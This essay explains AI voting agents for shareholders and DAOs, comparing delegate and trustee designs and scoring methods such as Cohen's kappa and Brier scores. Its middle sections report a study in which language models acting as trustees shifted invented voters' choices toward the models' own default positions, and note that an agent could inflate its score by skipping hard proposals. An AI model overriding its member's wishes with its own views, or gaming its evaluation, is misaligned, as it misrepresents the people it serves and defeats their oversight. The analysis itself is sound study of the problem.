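# How faithfully AI voting agents represent the members they vote for

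## What is an AI voting agent, and when is its vote faithful?

An AI voting agent is software that casts votes on behalf of one person or advises that person how to vote. The person, called the member or the principal, may be a shareholder, a citizen or someone who belongs to an online organisation. Most current designs use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because proposals and people's opinions of them both come as text.

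A small design shows the parts. Kirill, in *Need help with AI Delegate prototype*, sketched one for Arbitrum, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on how to run it. The member gives the agent examples of past proposals that she liked and disliked, plus a written description of her preferences. Suppose someone then asks the organisation for $3,000 to translate its documentation. The software passes the text of the request to the language model along with the member's material. The model first judges whether the matter is simple and low-risk enough for it to vote on at all. If so, it picks a vote, writes out its reasons and notifies her, and a day later it submits the vote unless she has cancelled it. Kirill thought such an agent could handle grants under $5,000 that the member would not bother to vote on anyway, and could advise on other matters or skip them. (Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder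 of Ethereum, has a related proposal, in which the agent asks its member when it is unsure.)

An agent has to store the member's views between the interview and the vote. Kirill wanted about ten strong examples for "few-shot" prompting, which adds the examples to the text the model reads before each decision and leaves the model itself unchanged. When another forum user doubted that ten would be enough, he replied that they were a start and that training data would come later. More elaborate designs keep a private memory of the member's statements and search it for passages relevant to the proposal. Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the member's material. All of these methods can lose some of the member's views. A one-page description won't cover most of what comes to a vote, and a search can miss the one remark that mattered.

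In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall started from principles instead of examples. He worked with Anthropic's Claude to write down his philosophy of corporate governance. He likes transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that replace evidence with ideology. He then gave his agent a real shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as his own. But this was a single proposal, and Hall judged the match after reading the recommendation. The result is stronger evidence that a plausible agent is easy to build than that the agent votes as its member would.

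### Why people want one

Hall's motive was mostly the amount voters have to read. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, which are proposed laws that citizens vote on directly, and the official guide was 128 pages long. Elections for legislators, judges, school boards and water districts appeared below the propositions. Most voters he knows research the top of the ballot and then guess or leave blanks further down.

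Shareholders also have many decisions to vote on. A share in a listed company usually carries a vote at the annual meeting on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Few owners attend, so they can vote by proxy, sending instructions to someone who casts the vote for them, but many do not. Individual ("retail") investors voted 28% of their shares in 2025, the lowest in nine years, while institutions voted 76.6%, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments and Important Trends*.

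*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that retail investors held 6 billion more shares in the 2026 season than in the season before and voted 2 billion more, according to Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes. The added votes equal a third of the added shares, so if the two years' counts are comparable, the overall voting rate can have risen only a little above 28%. More investors can also now use pass-through voting, which lets people who own part of a fund direct how the fund votes the shares it holds, including shares in companies they may never have heard of. More than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from about 400, and over 400,000 shareholders had enrolled.

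Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online bodies whose token holders vote on proposals, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. House of Stake, the DAO of the blockchain network NEAR, is fairly typical. Holders lock up tokens to get voting power, anyone may submit a proposal, a committee screens it, and votes are weighted by stake. Holders who don't have time to vote can give their voting power to a delegate, who in this setting is another person. House of Stake reported in its 2026 plans that some delegates had gathered substantial voting power while abstaining or barely taking part.

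The same figures suggest that not everybody wants a stand-in. Of 425 addresses that had locked NEAR tokens by March 2026, only 139 had delegated to another address, and House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence. But the count covers only these keener holders. It leaves out holders who never locked tokens, who might have the most use for an agent.

### Whose views does the agent carry?

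Builders use "AI delegate" for systems that have little in common beyond using a language model. They differ in where the views they represent come from.

Kirill's and Hall's agents are personal, each built from one member's views. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* proposes using such agents for discussion as well as voting. Each person's agent would learn her views, deliberate on her behalf with other people's agents and come back to her for revision.

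*Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*, by Blockful, a developer of governance tools for DAOs, describes agents with openly declared biases that members can choose between. The first agent worked in ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for Ethereum addresses. Blockful instructed it to vote "with a strong preference toward funding public goods projects", meaning open-source software that anyone can use and that benefits the ENS ecosystem. The agent reads each new proposal along with this instruction and the DAO's constitution, then votes yes or no and gives a reason. Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* announced five such agents for Arbitrum. Token holders would choose the biases of three in an online contest, and Blockful would write the other two, one for public goods and one for the DAO's longevity. Blockful planned to ask the DAO to delegate a million ARB, Arbitrum's token,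 to each agent. It said its agents had already cast on-chain votes in ENS by then.

An institution can also run an agent on a policy of its own. JPMorgan's asset-management arm, with more than $7 trillion in client assets, votes shares in thousands of companies. Large investors often rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote, and Hall puts the market share of the two biggest, ISS and Glass Lewis, at over 90%. In January 2026 JPMorgan dropped both for its US votes in favour of an in-house system, Proxy IQ. According to the bank's memo, as quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026), Proxy IQ gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The Wall Street Journal's account of the memo, excerpted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, adds that the bank will manage its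 votes on the platform and that the AI will give recommendations to portfolio managers. So people remain between the recommendation and the vote, at least on paper, although Fortune (2026) reported that the bank would "rely solely" on the AI-driven platform, which sounds as if software casts the votes. A company spokesperson, cited by Banking Dive, expected the switch to be complete in the first quarter of 2026.

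JPMorgan has published little about how Proxy IQ reaches its recommendations. Hall, who separately prompted a model to imitate ISS, points out that someone still has to decide which principles such a system follows.

Of these systems, only the personal agent can be faithful or unfaithful to a particular person. An ENS member might like public goods but want to refuse one grant because the team missed its last deadline. If she has delegated to Blockful's public-goods agent and it votes yes, it has followed its published instruction. She can fairly complain that the agent suits her badly, and one could count how often its votes match her views, but it was not set up to represent her in particular. A JPMorgan client who disagrees with a vote has even less basis for calling Proxy IQ unfaithful. JPMorgan describes its inputs as meeting data, and its users are the bank's portfolio managers, so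 the sensible test is whether it applies the bank's policy correctly.

The distinction is not sharp. Blockful also wanted to let people "prompt their own Delegates into existence", and a member who writes her delegate's bias herself has made a personal agent, though one with only a paragraph of information about her.

### What NEAR planned and what it released

A plan for personal agents can easily turn into something else, as happened at NEAR. An early working group at House of Stake had already listed "voting autonomously" among the things an AI assistant might do. The first full plan, *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* by Jack Laing of the NEAR Foundation, proposed measuring progress partly by "the fidelity of agents to stakeholder preferences". Laing wanted agents to gain autonomy only as that fidelity improved.

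His draft had two stages of representation. "Archetypes", due in the last quarter of 2025, would be ready-made personas, each standing for a large cluster of opinion among members. "Digital twins", due a quarter later, would let a member take the nearest archetype and adapt it with a private memory. Members would rate their agent after every proposal to help correct it. When a forum user asked when AI agents might take over the whole process, Laing answered that he expected it to be years before they held most of the voting power, "if ever".

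Readers found the draft overloaded, and the final version, NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, cut it to three products. A dashboard for reading and screening proposals would come at the end of 2025, followed by a "Delegate Agent" in the first quarter of 2026 and a "Manager Agent", which would add and remove committee members, in the second quarter.

The cut changed the middle product, the Delegate Agent, which was to vote on the basis of the dashboard's evaluations. At first, the dashboard would check whether a proposal was clear, complete and in the right template, and whether it fitted NEAR's mission, values and current priorities. None of these checks would involve individual members' views. Personalisation remained only as the last item on a list of possible upgrades. The first version of the agent would therefore have applied a house policy, much as Proxy IQ does, and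 a member who delegated to it would have been backing NEAR's stated priorities. One commenter thought even this was premature and wanted to limit how much voting power the agent could hold.

NEAR released the dashboard, which Laing and his colleague James Waugh announced as a test version in *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)* (2025). It summarizes proposals and debates, screens drafts automatically, and has a chatbot that answers questions about proposals. Laing and Waugh also promised an "AI Delegate Preview" before the end of the year, an early experiment with an agent that would vote based on the dashboard's analysis. A few weeks later they froze the feature list to improve the existing features, especially chat. Later updates in the same thread concern chat, search and posting to the forum.

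Neither NEAR Foundation nor House of Stake brought the AI delegate back in its plans for 2026. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* covers the year quarter by quarter, from making it easier to lock tokens to "procedural transparency". House of Stake planned a season from April to December 2026 that narrowed its mandate to economic policy and paused the role of Endorsed Delegate, a formally approved human representative. Voting continues, and in early November EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026) reported a successful vote to lower the ceiling on new tokens. A quiet trial of a voting agent is possible, but none of these documents records one. As far as the public record shows, in late 2026 NEAR has an AI tool that helps people read proposals, and its voting agent is still a plan.

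### Preference faithfulness

Preference faithfulness is how closely an agent's votes match the views of the member it represents. The same agent can be faithful to one token holder and unfaithful to another, so faithfulness has to be assessed separately for each member. This takes many votes, because an agent that voted at random on yes-or-no questions would still match its member about half the time. An agent that only advises can be more or less faithful in the same way, but the member can overrule it.

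An agent can vote with the winning side and still misrepresent its member. NEAR's vote on new tokens passed with 99.96% support, but an agent that voted yes for one of the few opponents would have voted against that member's wishes. Voting with the majority is easy to mistake for faithfulness because anyone can work out from a DAO's published results how often an agent backed the winner, whereas a member who did not vote has left no record of what she wanted.

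A faithful vote can still be a bad decision. If a member wants to fund a project and her agent votes to fund it, the vote is faithful even if the project collapses within a month and the money is lost. An agent can also make a sound decision that its member disagrees with. NEAR's planned agent, for example, might have backed a clear and complete proposal that fitted every stated priority, even though the member it represented thought the price was too high.

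Satisfaction is the hardest of these to distinguish from faithfulness, because asking the member seems an obvious test. A member can read a fluent explanation, give her agent the top rating and never notice that it voted for a fee increase she had told it to oppose. Another may give her agent a low rating for a vote that followed her instructions exactly, because she disliked the outcome. Laing's draft, which uses ratings collected after each proposal, would have counted the first agent as a success and "corrected" the second. The ratings would come much closer to measuring faithfulness if each member wrote down her own vote before seeing the agent's.

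## Should the agent copy the member's vote or serve the member's interests?

A member's view of a proposal can change, and an agent could be faithful to any of her views. She may oppose the proposal on seeing the title, support it after reading the text, and change her mind again after talking to other people. What she supports may also be bad for her. The agent's builder has to decide whether it should follow one of these views or serve her interests, because these options can lead to opposite votes.

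### Four targets for one vote

Suppose a DAO is voting on a three-year, $200,000 contract with a firm that checks its software for security holes. One member has told her agent that the DAO spends too much. She has seen only the proposal's title and price, and if asked today, she would say no. An agent meant to copy the vote she would cast now should also vote no.

Copying the member's vote is the easiest target to check, since anyone can ask her how she would vote. It is also a strange target for an agent that has read the whole proposal, because the agent would have to ignore everything she hasn't read. An agent that perfectly reproduced the guesses people make towards the bottom of a long ballot would save them a few minutes, but the guesses would be no better informed.

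Further down in the proposal, a member who dislikes spending would read that the new contract replaces two old ones that cost $300,000 between them, and she would then vote yes. Her opinion of spending would be the same, but she would now know what the proposal does. Testers can check this target too, although she might need half an hour to read each proposal.

Then she thinks about it for a week. Another member points out that the DAO never invited competing bids, a practice she has complained about before, and she decides she would rather lose the savings than let it continue. Her vote after reflection is no. This vote is much harder to predict, and there may not be a single right answer, because she might have stayed at yes if she had talked to different people. The agent would have to guess at her conversations as well as her values.

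In *Vox Populi Vox Dei*, Harel and Malchai defend a similar target for human representatives. They argue that a representative should take up the worldview of the people he represents, and that this often means acting against those people's actual convictions. The member's dislike of uncontested contracts was part of her outlook even on the day she would have voted yes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" (2004) takes the idea much further. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI acting on the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to deliberate.

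The member's interests may again favor the opposite vote. She keeps most of her savings in the DAO's tokens, the old contracts run out next month, and a round of bidding would leave the software unchecked for half a year. If thieves found a security flaw in that time, she could lose a large part of what she owns. An agent that serves her financial interests should therefore vote yes. She might accept every fact in that argument and still vote no, because she is willing to take the risk. Her vote therefore can't show whether the agent served her interests, and whoever scores the agent needs some other standard of what is good for her.

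A single vote also doesn't show which target an agent is pursuing. An agent could vote no on this contract because it copied the member's first reaction or because it predicted what she would decide after her week of thinking.

### Burke's case for judgement

Political theorists have long argued over the same choice for human representatives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Suzanne Dovi distinguishes delegates, who follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgment of the best action. An agent fits the delegate model if it aims at the vote its member would cast now or after reading, and the trustee model if it votes for her interests. An agent that aims at the vote she would cast after reflection fits neither model neatly, because it uses her values but has to do the reflecting itself.

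Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, after he was declared one of the city's two members of Parliament. The other winner, Henry Cruger, had just told the same crowd that he favoured binding instructions from voters. Burke agreed that a representative should give his constituents' wishes great weight and always put their interests before his own. But he refused to give up his judgement, and told the voters that a representative who "sacrifices it to your opinion" betrays them.

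Burke mainly objected to voters deciding before the discussion had begun, perhaps three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments. He said the voters' will should certainly prevail if government were only a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of reason.

Burke's argument applies quite well to AI agents. A member who writes her instructions in January doesn't know what arguments people will make about a proposal in June, while the agent can read them all before it votes. This is a good reason for the agent to use new information, which it already does if it tries to vote as the member would after reading those arguments. But it does not justify replacing the member's values with different ones, so it supports less than Burke wanted.

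Burke's other argument doesn't apply to a personal voting agent. He told the voters of Bristol that Parliament was an assembly of one nation with one interest, and that its members should not promote a local interest that was plainly against the good of everyone else, so his trustee put the country first. A shareholder who appoints a personal agent has not asked it to vote for the good of all shareholders. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose work is summarised in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates three questions that Burke treated as one. They are whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement he relies on, and how far he responds to sanctions such as losing an election. An AI agent could aim only at its member's good and still use its own judgement of what that is.

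Bristol dealt with Burke through sanctions. He acted against his constituents' wishes on some issues, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he could not have won again, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The editor of the speech thinks Burke may well have been right on those issues, but he lost the voters' support anyway. A member can get rid of her agent too, but first she has to notice that it voted against her wishes, and people mostly want an agent so that they don't have to follow every vote.

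### The case for following wishes

Dovi cites James Madison, who called representative government a delegation of government to a few elected citizens. Madison also warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." For AI agents, this warning is a good reason to prefer the delegate model. A member who hands over her judgement needs some reason to believe that the agent's is better. If the agent only follows her wishes, she can compare each vote with what she wanted and correct the agent when they differ.

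Errors also spread less when agents copy their members' votes. One member's mistake affects only one vote, whereas if a thousand agents use the same language model to judge what is good for their members, one bad answer can change a thousand votes. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move towards trustees could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide the models.

A perfect copy of a member's vote includes the member's mistakes, but an agent doesn't have to be a trustee to correct them. Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) still frames the debate, imagined going to a financial conference in place of a man called Jones, who is hopeless with numbers. Jones would despair at the figures and probably choose badly, but he did not send her there to do the same. He presumably wants to make money and is bad at working out how. An agent that knows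 what he wants and can read the figures would vote as he would if he understood them, which is the vote he would cast after reading, with some arithmetic added.

Pitkin concluded that each side was partly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as writing that a representative has to promote the principal's interest, but in a way that is "responsive to the principal's wishes". He may sometimes depart from those wishes, but he then owes the principal reasons, and on Dovi's reading Pitkin would judge him by those reasons. So an agent might vote for the security contract against its member's settled view if it could give a reason she might accept, such as the danger to her savings. Pitkin also thought that there should be no serious, persistent conflict between representative and principal, so an agent that overruled its member every month would not be representing her, however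 good its reasons were.

Members can also reduce the conflict by choosing a suitable agent at the start. In Jane Mansbridge's "selection model", people pick a representative who already wants what they want, so they have less need to supervise him. Blockful's agents with declared biases offer a crude version of this, because a sentence about an agent's stance on public goods leaves most of a member's views unstated.

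A trustee has to know what the member's interests are, and the theory gives little help with this. Dovi notes that Pitkin never adequately explained how to identify objective interests, the things that are good for people whatever they want. Brian Barry proposed that a policy is in someone's interest if it increases her opportunities to get what she wants. The security contract does that by protecting the member's savings, but she also wants contracts to go out to competing bidders, and a yes vote makes that less likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have no agreed account of interests that researchers could measure, and political scientists have turned to expressed preferences. The builder of an AI trustee has to write down what counts as good for the member or leave that judgment to the language model.

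### What language models do as trustees

Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026) tested what happens when the language model decides. They released the study in October 2025 and published the final version in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, first as sets of demographic traits and then as short biographies. There were 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One of the Democrats is Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old from San Diego who has a management job at a technology firm and plays on a local soccer team.

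The votes concerned fifteen policies. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage and increasing immigration. On the other five, the researchers judged that experts largely favour restricting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, adding fluoride to water and requiring vaccination for school. Each policy also had a reversed wording, so a yes to one version meant a no to the other.

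The researchers tested four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. All four now have successors. To find a model's default vote, the researchers asked whether the policy would benefit society, without mentioning a voter. For a delegate's vote, they supplied a biography and asked how this person would vote, using five different wordings. They calculated a trustee's vote from the model's scores, from 0 to 100, for how good it would be for this person if the policy passed and if it failed.

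They used two formulas for this. Both contain a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts, but it works in opposite directions. In the discounting formula, the model scores six consecutive periods of five years, and the total for each option is

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. The trustee votes yes if yes has the higher total. At α = 1 all thirty years count equally, so this is the most long-term setting. At α = 0.5 each period counts half as much as the one before it. Say that yes scores 40 for the first five years and 70 for every later period, while no scores 60 throughout. At α = 1, yes wins by 390 to 360. At α = 0.5, no wins by about 118 to 108.

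The other formula uses only one short-term and one long-term score for each option:

U(α) = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long)

At α = 1 only the short term counts, and α = 0 is the most long-term setting. In one of the published examples, Claude considers universal healthcare for Maria, an invented Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. It gives yes a score of 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and gives no 75 and 50. The vote is therefore yes when α is below 0.5 and no otherwise. When the researchers asked Claude to predict Maria's own vote, it answered no.

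Fulay and colleagues average the two methods on a single scale of α, with α = 1 as the long-term end, when they compare parties and incomes. They presumably reversed α in the short–long formula first, although they don't say so, because otherwise the average would mix short-term votes with long-term ones.

On the contested policies, all four models voted closer to their own defaults when they scored the voter's long-term welfare instead of predicting her choice.

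| Language model | Delegate votes that match its default | Long-term trustee votes that match its default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92% on average. Some of the overall movement comes from a tendency to favour yes. GPT-4o mini's scores imply that 99% of the voters should support a higher minimum wage, and that 61% should also support keeping it where it is or lowering it. The larger models show less of this tendency. If one averages the published figures for the reversed wordings alone, Claude Sonnet's agreement with its default still rises from about 57% to 70%.

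On the policies with expert consensus, trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet's votes moved 17 points towards the experts, and Claude Haiku's moved 4. GPT-4o mini's votes moved away from the experts on average, which Fulay and colleagues attribute to unstable answers on tariffs and genetically modified food. Its trustee votes supported both allowing such food (100%) and banning it (97%).

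Fulay and colleagues count the movement towards experts as a possible benefit of the trustee model, but their design can't really establish that. On these five policies the models' defaults were also the experts' positions, except that Claude Sonnet opposed both banning genetically modified food and allowing it. A language model that moved towards its own default on every subject, whatever the experts thought, would produce much the same results. Separating the two explanations would require policies on which the experts agree and the model's default is wrong.

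Republican and poorer voters accounted for most of the change. On contested policies, 19% of Republicans' delegate votes matched the default, compared with nearly 62% of their long-term trustee votes. The share rose from 78% to 81% for Independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% among voters with incomes under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those with incomes above $100,000. This pattern arises partly because Democrats already held most of the default positions, so a model could not move them much closer. On the consensus policies, agreement with the experts also rose, from 68% to 87% among Republicans and from 79% to 88% among the poorer voters.

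Margaret Anne Thompson, another of the invented voters, is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports a daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. When acting as her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it, reasoning that she needs the money. Yes therefore wins at every value of α. The published reasoning mentions neither the taxes that would pay for the pension nor her belief in self-reliance. A vote based only on whether the pension would leave her better off ignores her politics, though that is a reasonable question to consider.

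The experiment measures how far votes move when the prompt changes from predicting someone's choice to judging her welfare. With Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o they moved a long way, towards the models' own opinions. The experiment doesn't measure faithfulness to real people, because GPT-4o invented the voters. As Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can check whether these voters would have cast the delegate votes or whether the trustee votes would have been good for them. Invented Republicans may also be more uniformly Republican than real ones, in which case the 19% is too low and the shift too large.

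That is a strong reason for a personal agent to aim at the vote its member would cast after reading the proposal. The agent can then use what it has read while still relying on her values, and she can check the result by reading the proposal and voting herself. Fulay and colleagues liken systems that mirror preferences to sycophantic chatbots, which tell users what they want to hear. But an agent can vote as its member wishes and still tell her plainly if its analysis suggests that she is hurting her own interests.

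### Is a predicted vote a vote?

Even an agent that always predicted its member's vote correctly might leave out something that matters about voting, because a vote is also something the member does, and a prediction is only information about her. Similarly, a person has not accepted an invitation until she replies, even if a friend knows for certain that she will accept.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, give several reasons why this matters. Based mainly on research from 2023 and 2024, they doubt that current systems can predict people's votes reliably, but they assume for the sake of argument that the agents work well. They even grant that such agents could represent voters more faithfully than politicians do.

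Lazar and Manuali still think that people would lose the good of taking part in politics, which on a view going back to Aristotle is part of living well, and that people can't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to software. People would also lose chances to change their minds. An agent built from one survey treats its member's preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali concede that repeated rounds of questions could correct this, but the questions would not replace meeting opponents, seeing the matter from their side and adjusting one's view as a result. They also expect collective decisions to suffer, because political opponents bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and because agents might be less diverse in their thinking than the people they represent.

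How much this matters depends on the vote. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that democratic values matter much more when the state's power to coerce is at stake than in decisions about how chatbots should talk. A small shareholder who skips a vote on executive pay loses little opportunity to exercise civic virtue. Individual investors leave most of their shares unvoted, so without an agent to predict her vote, she probably wouldn't vote at all. A citizen loses more if she used to argue with her neighbours before every referendum and now leaves the decision to her agent.

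The member does at least appoint the agent herself. A human proxy's votes at a shareholder meeting count as the shareholder's because she authorised the proxy to cast them, even if she didn't make each choice. The objection that an agent's votes are not the member's own would be much stronger if nobody had appointed an agent. If a government predicted the votes of citizens who stayed at home and added them to the count, those citizens would not have voted, however accurate the predictions were. A member with a personal agent did act, but only by choosing the agent, possibly months before anyone wrote the proposal.

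Lazar and Manuali also find it hard to see why anyone should accept defeat by agents, whereas people can accept defeat in an ordinary majority vote because they saw how the procedure worked. This seems too strong, because a DAO can count agents' votes by the same simple majority as human ones, and anyone can check the sum. But the losers cannot check whether the winning votes were the ones those members wanted. If a proposal passes by 2% and the losing side suspects that one in ten of the winning agents misrepresented its member, they would need evidence about the agents as well as a correct count to be reassured.

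## How is agreement between agent and member scored?

Evidence about an agent has to start from votes that its member cast herself and that the agent has never seen. Testers call these held-out votes. They give the agent the same proposals and compare its choices with hers. The obvious score is the agreement rate, the share of test votes on which agent and member choose the same option:

agreement rate = matching votes / all test votes

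Most studies lead with this number because anyone can understand it. Unfortunately, it can make a useless agent look excellent.

### The agent that always votes For

Suppose a member votes For on 90 of 100 proposals and Against on the other 10. An agent that votes For every time, without reading anything, agrees with her on 90%. A second agent reads the proposals and votes Against on 8 of the 10 she opposed, but also on 13 she supported. It matches 77 of her For votes and 8 of her Against votes, so its agreement rate is 85%, lower than that of the agent that reads nothing.

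Its score comes entirely from the base rate, meaning how often the member chooses each option. Two common scores correct for this. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise if agent and member kept their own proportions of For and Against but voted without any connection to each other:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The agent that reads, which votes For 79 times, has a pₑ of 0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21 = 0.732 and a kappa of (0.85 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732), or about 0.44. The agent that always votes For has a kappa of 0 because its pₒ and pₑ are both 0.90.

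Balanced accuracy works out the agreement rate separately for each of the member's choices and averages the results:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of For votes matched + share of Against votes matched)

| | Always votes For | Reads the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| For votes matched | 90 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| Against votes matched | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
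| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |

Kappa still depends on the base rate. If the member split her votes evenly and the agent matched her For and Against votes at the same rates as before, the agent's kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.66. Balanced accuracy would stay at 83%, but it gives each of her ten Against votes nine times the weight of a For vote, so a single lucky match can raise it by five points. She might also reasonably prefer the agent that always votes For, which casts 10 wrong votes while the other casts 15, depending on how much each kind of mistake matters to her. A tester's safest option is to publish the counts in the first two rows of the table, since anyone can work out the rest from them.

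Kappa and the agreement rate can also rank topics in opposite order on real data. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a language model answered survey questions as each of 1,052 Americans. When the model had only a demographic profile, it matched people on 65% of questions about facts and behaviour and on 62% of questions about politics. But kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.08 for facts and behaviour and 0.16 for politics.

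DAO votes are especially prone to this because so many are lopsided. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran a voting agent on about 3,400 past proposals from eight DAOs, and its choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time. Half of these proposals passed or failed with about 99% or more of the voting power on the winning side. The agent matched the outcome on 99.1% of the two-option proposals that called for a change to the protocol, which made up three quarters of the total, and on 63.7% of the other two-option proposals. When the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the outcome 54.2% of the time.

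Capponi and colleagues compare the 92.5% with human voters, who chose the winning option 76.6% of the time on average. They take this as support for substituting the agent for an average voter. But the comparison measures how often votes match the outcome, not how faithfully the agent represents any member.

### Abstentions, several options and rankings

Suppose a member votes on 60 of 100 proposals and abstains on 40, while her agent votes on all 100 and matches 54 of her 60 votes. If testers drop the abstentions, the agreement rate is 90%. If they treat Abstain as a third option, it is 54%. The second figure is right if she deliberately chose Abstain, because the agent voted when she wanted to stay out. But if she was on holiday, testers have nothing to compare the agent's other 40 votes with and should leave them out.

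When an agent abstains on some proposals, testers need both its agreement rate on the votes it casts and its coverage, the share of proposals it votes on. An agent that votes on 50 of 100 proposals and matches the member on 45 of them has an agreement rate of 90% and a coverage of 50%. If testers reported only the agreement rate, a builder could raise the agent's score by having it skip difficult proposals.

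An agent is less likely to match a member's vote by luck when there are more options. On close votes, the agent in *DAO-AI* picked the winner 58% of the time when there were two options and 42% when there were more, but the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean its judgement was worse. Kappa can be used unchanged for these votes, and balanced accuracy becomes an average over all the options. If the options have an order, such as budgets of $100,000, $200,000 and $1 million, an exact-match score penalises a near miss as much as a choice from the other end of the scale, so the average distance between the agent's and the member's choices is worth reporting too.

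Some votes ask for a ranking. Kendall's tau takes every pair of items and counts how many pairs agent and member put in the same order (S) and how many in the opposite order (O):

τ = (S − O) / (S + O)

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Suppose a member ranks four grant applications as wallet, bridge, translation, festival, and her agent swaps the wallet and the bridge. Five of the six pairs are still in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Swapping the last two applications would also give 0.67. But if the DAO funds only the top choice, only the first swap gives her vote to the wrong project. Testers should therefore score whichever part of the ranking the voting rule uses.

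A simpler method is to show people two proposals at a time and ask which they prefer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used a Brazilian experiment of this kind to test language models. An agent can't score well on such pairs by always voting For, although it can still raise its score by favoring popular proposals. Machine learning researchers often add an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's positive answers that are right with the share of real positives it finds. F1 adds no information for pairs, because each wrong pick wrongly accepts one proposal and wrongly rejects the other. The two kinds of error are therefore equal in number, and F1 equals the agreement rate.

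### Weights and probabilities

A member may care far more about some votes than others. Testers can ask her to give each vote a weight w and then calculate

weighted agreement = sum of w over matching votes / sum of w over all votes

Suppose the security contract from the earlier example has a weight of 10 and nine small grants have a weight of 1 each. An agent that matches the member on every grant but not on the contract scores 90% without weights and 9/19, or 47%, with them. She has to set the weights before she sees the agent's votes, because otherwise she might decide that the votes it got wrong were not that important.

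Token holdings are a poor substitute for these weights, because a member's voting power rises when she buys tokens, whatever the DAO is voting on. Capponi and colleagues weight each human voter's record by her voting power on each proposal, which suits their question about economic influence.

An agent can also give a probability instead of a bare choice, and this allows a finer test. The Brier score is the average squared error of these probabilities:

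Brier score = average of (p − v)²

Here p is the probability the agent gave to For, and v is 1 if the member voted For and 0 if she didn't. Lower is better. (With several options, one adds up the squared errors over all of them.)

The member in the earlier example votes For on 90 of 100 proposals. An agent that always gives For a 90% probability has a Brier score of 0.09. A second agent gives For a 100% probability on 80 proposals, all of which she supports, and 50% on the other 20, of which she supports 10. Its Brier score is 0.05. If it votes For whenever it is undecided, it agrees with her 90% of the time, the same as an agent that always votes For, but its probabilities also show which 20 proposals someone should ask her about.

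Both of these agents are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. Calibration alone is therefore not worth much. The Brier skill score shows the difference by comparing an agent with a reference forecast, usually the base rate:

skill = 1 − (agent's Brier score / reference Brier score)

The agent that always answers 90% has a skill of 0, and the other agent has a skill of 0.44. Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they collected probabilities for 200 of their participants. The simulation with only a demographic profile was slightly better calibrated than the one with a full interview and survey answers, but its skill was 0.03, compared with 0.28 for the fuller simulation.

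### When people disagree with themselves

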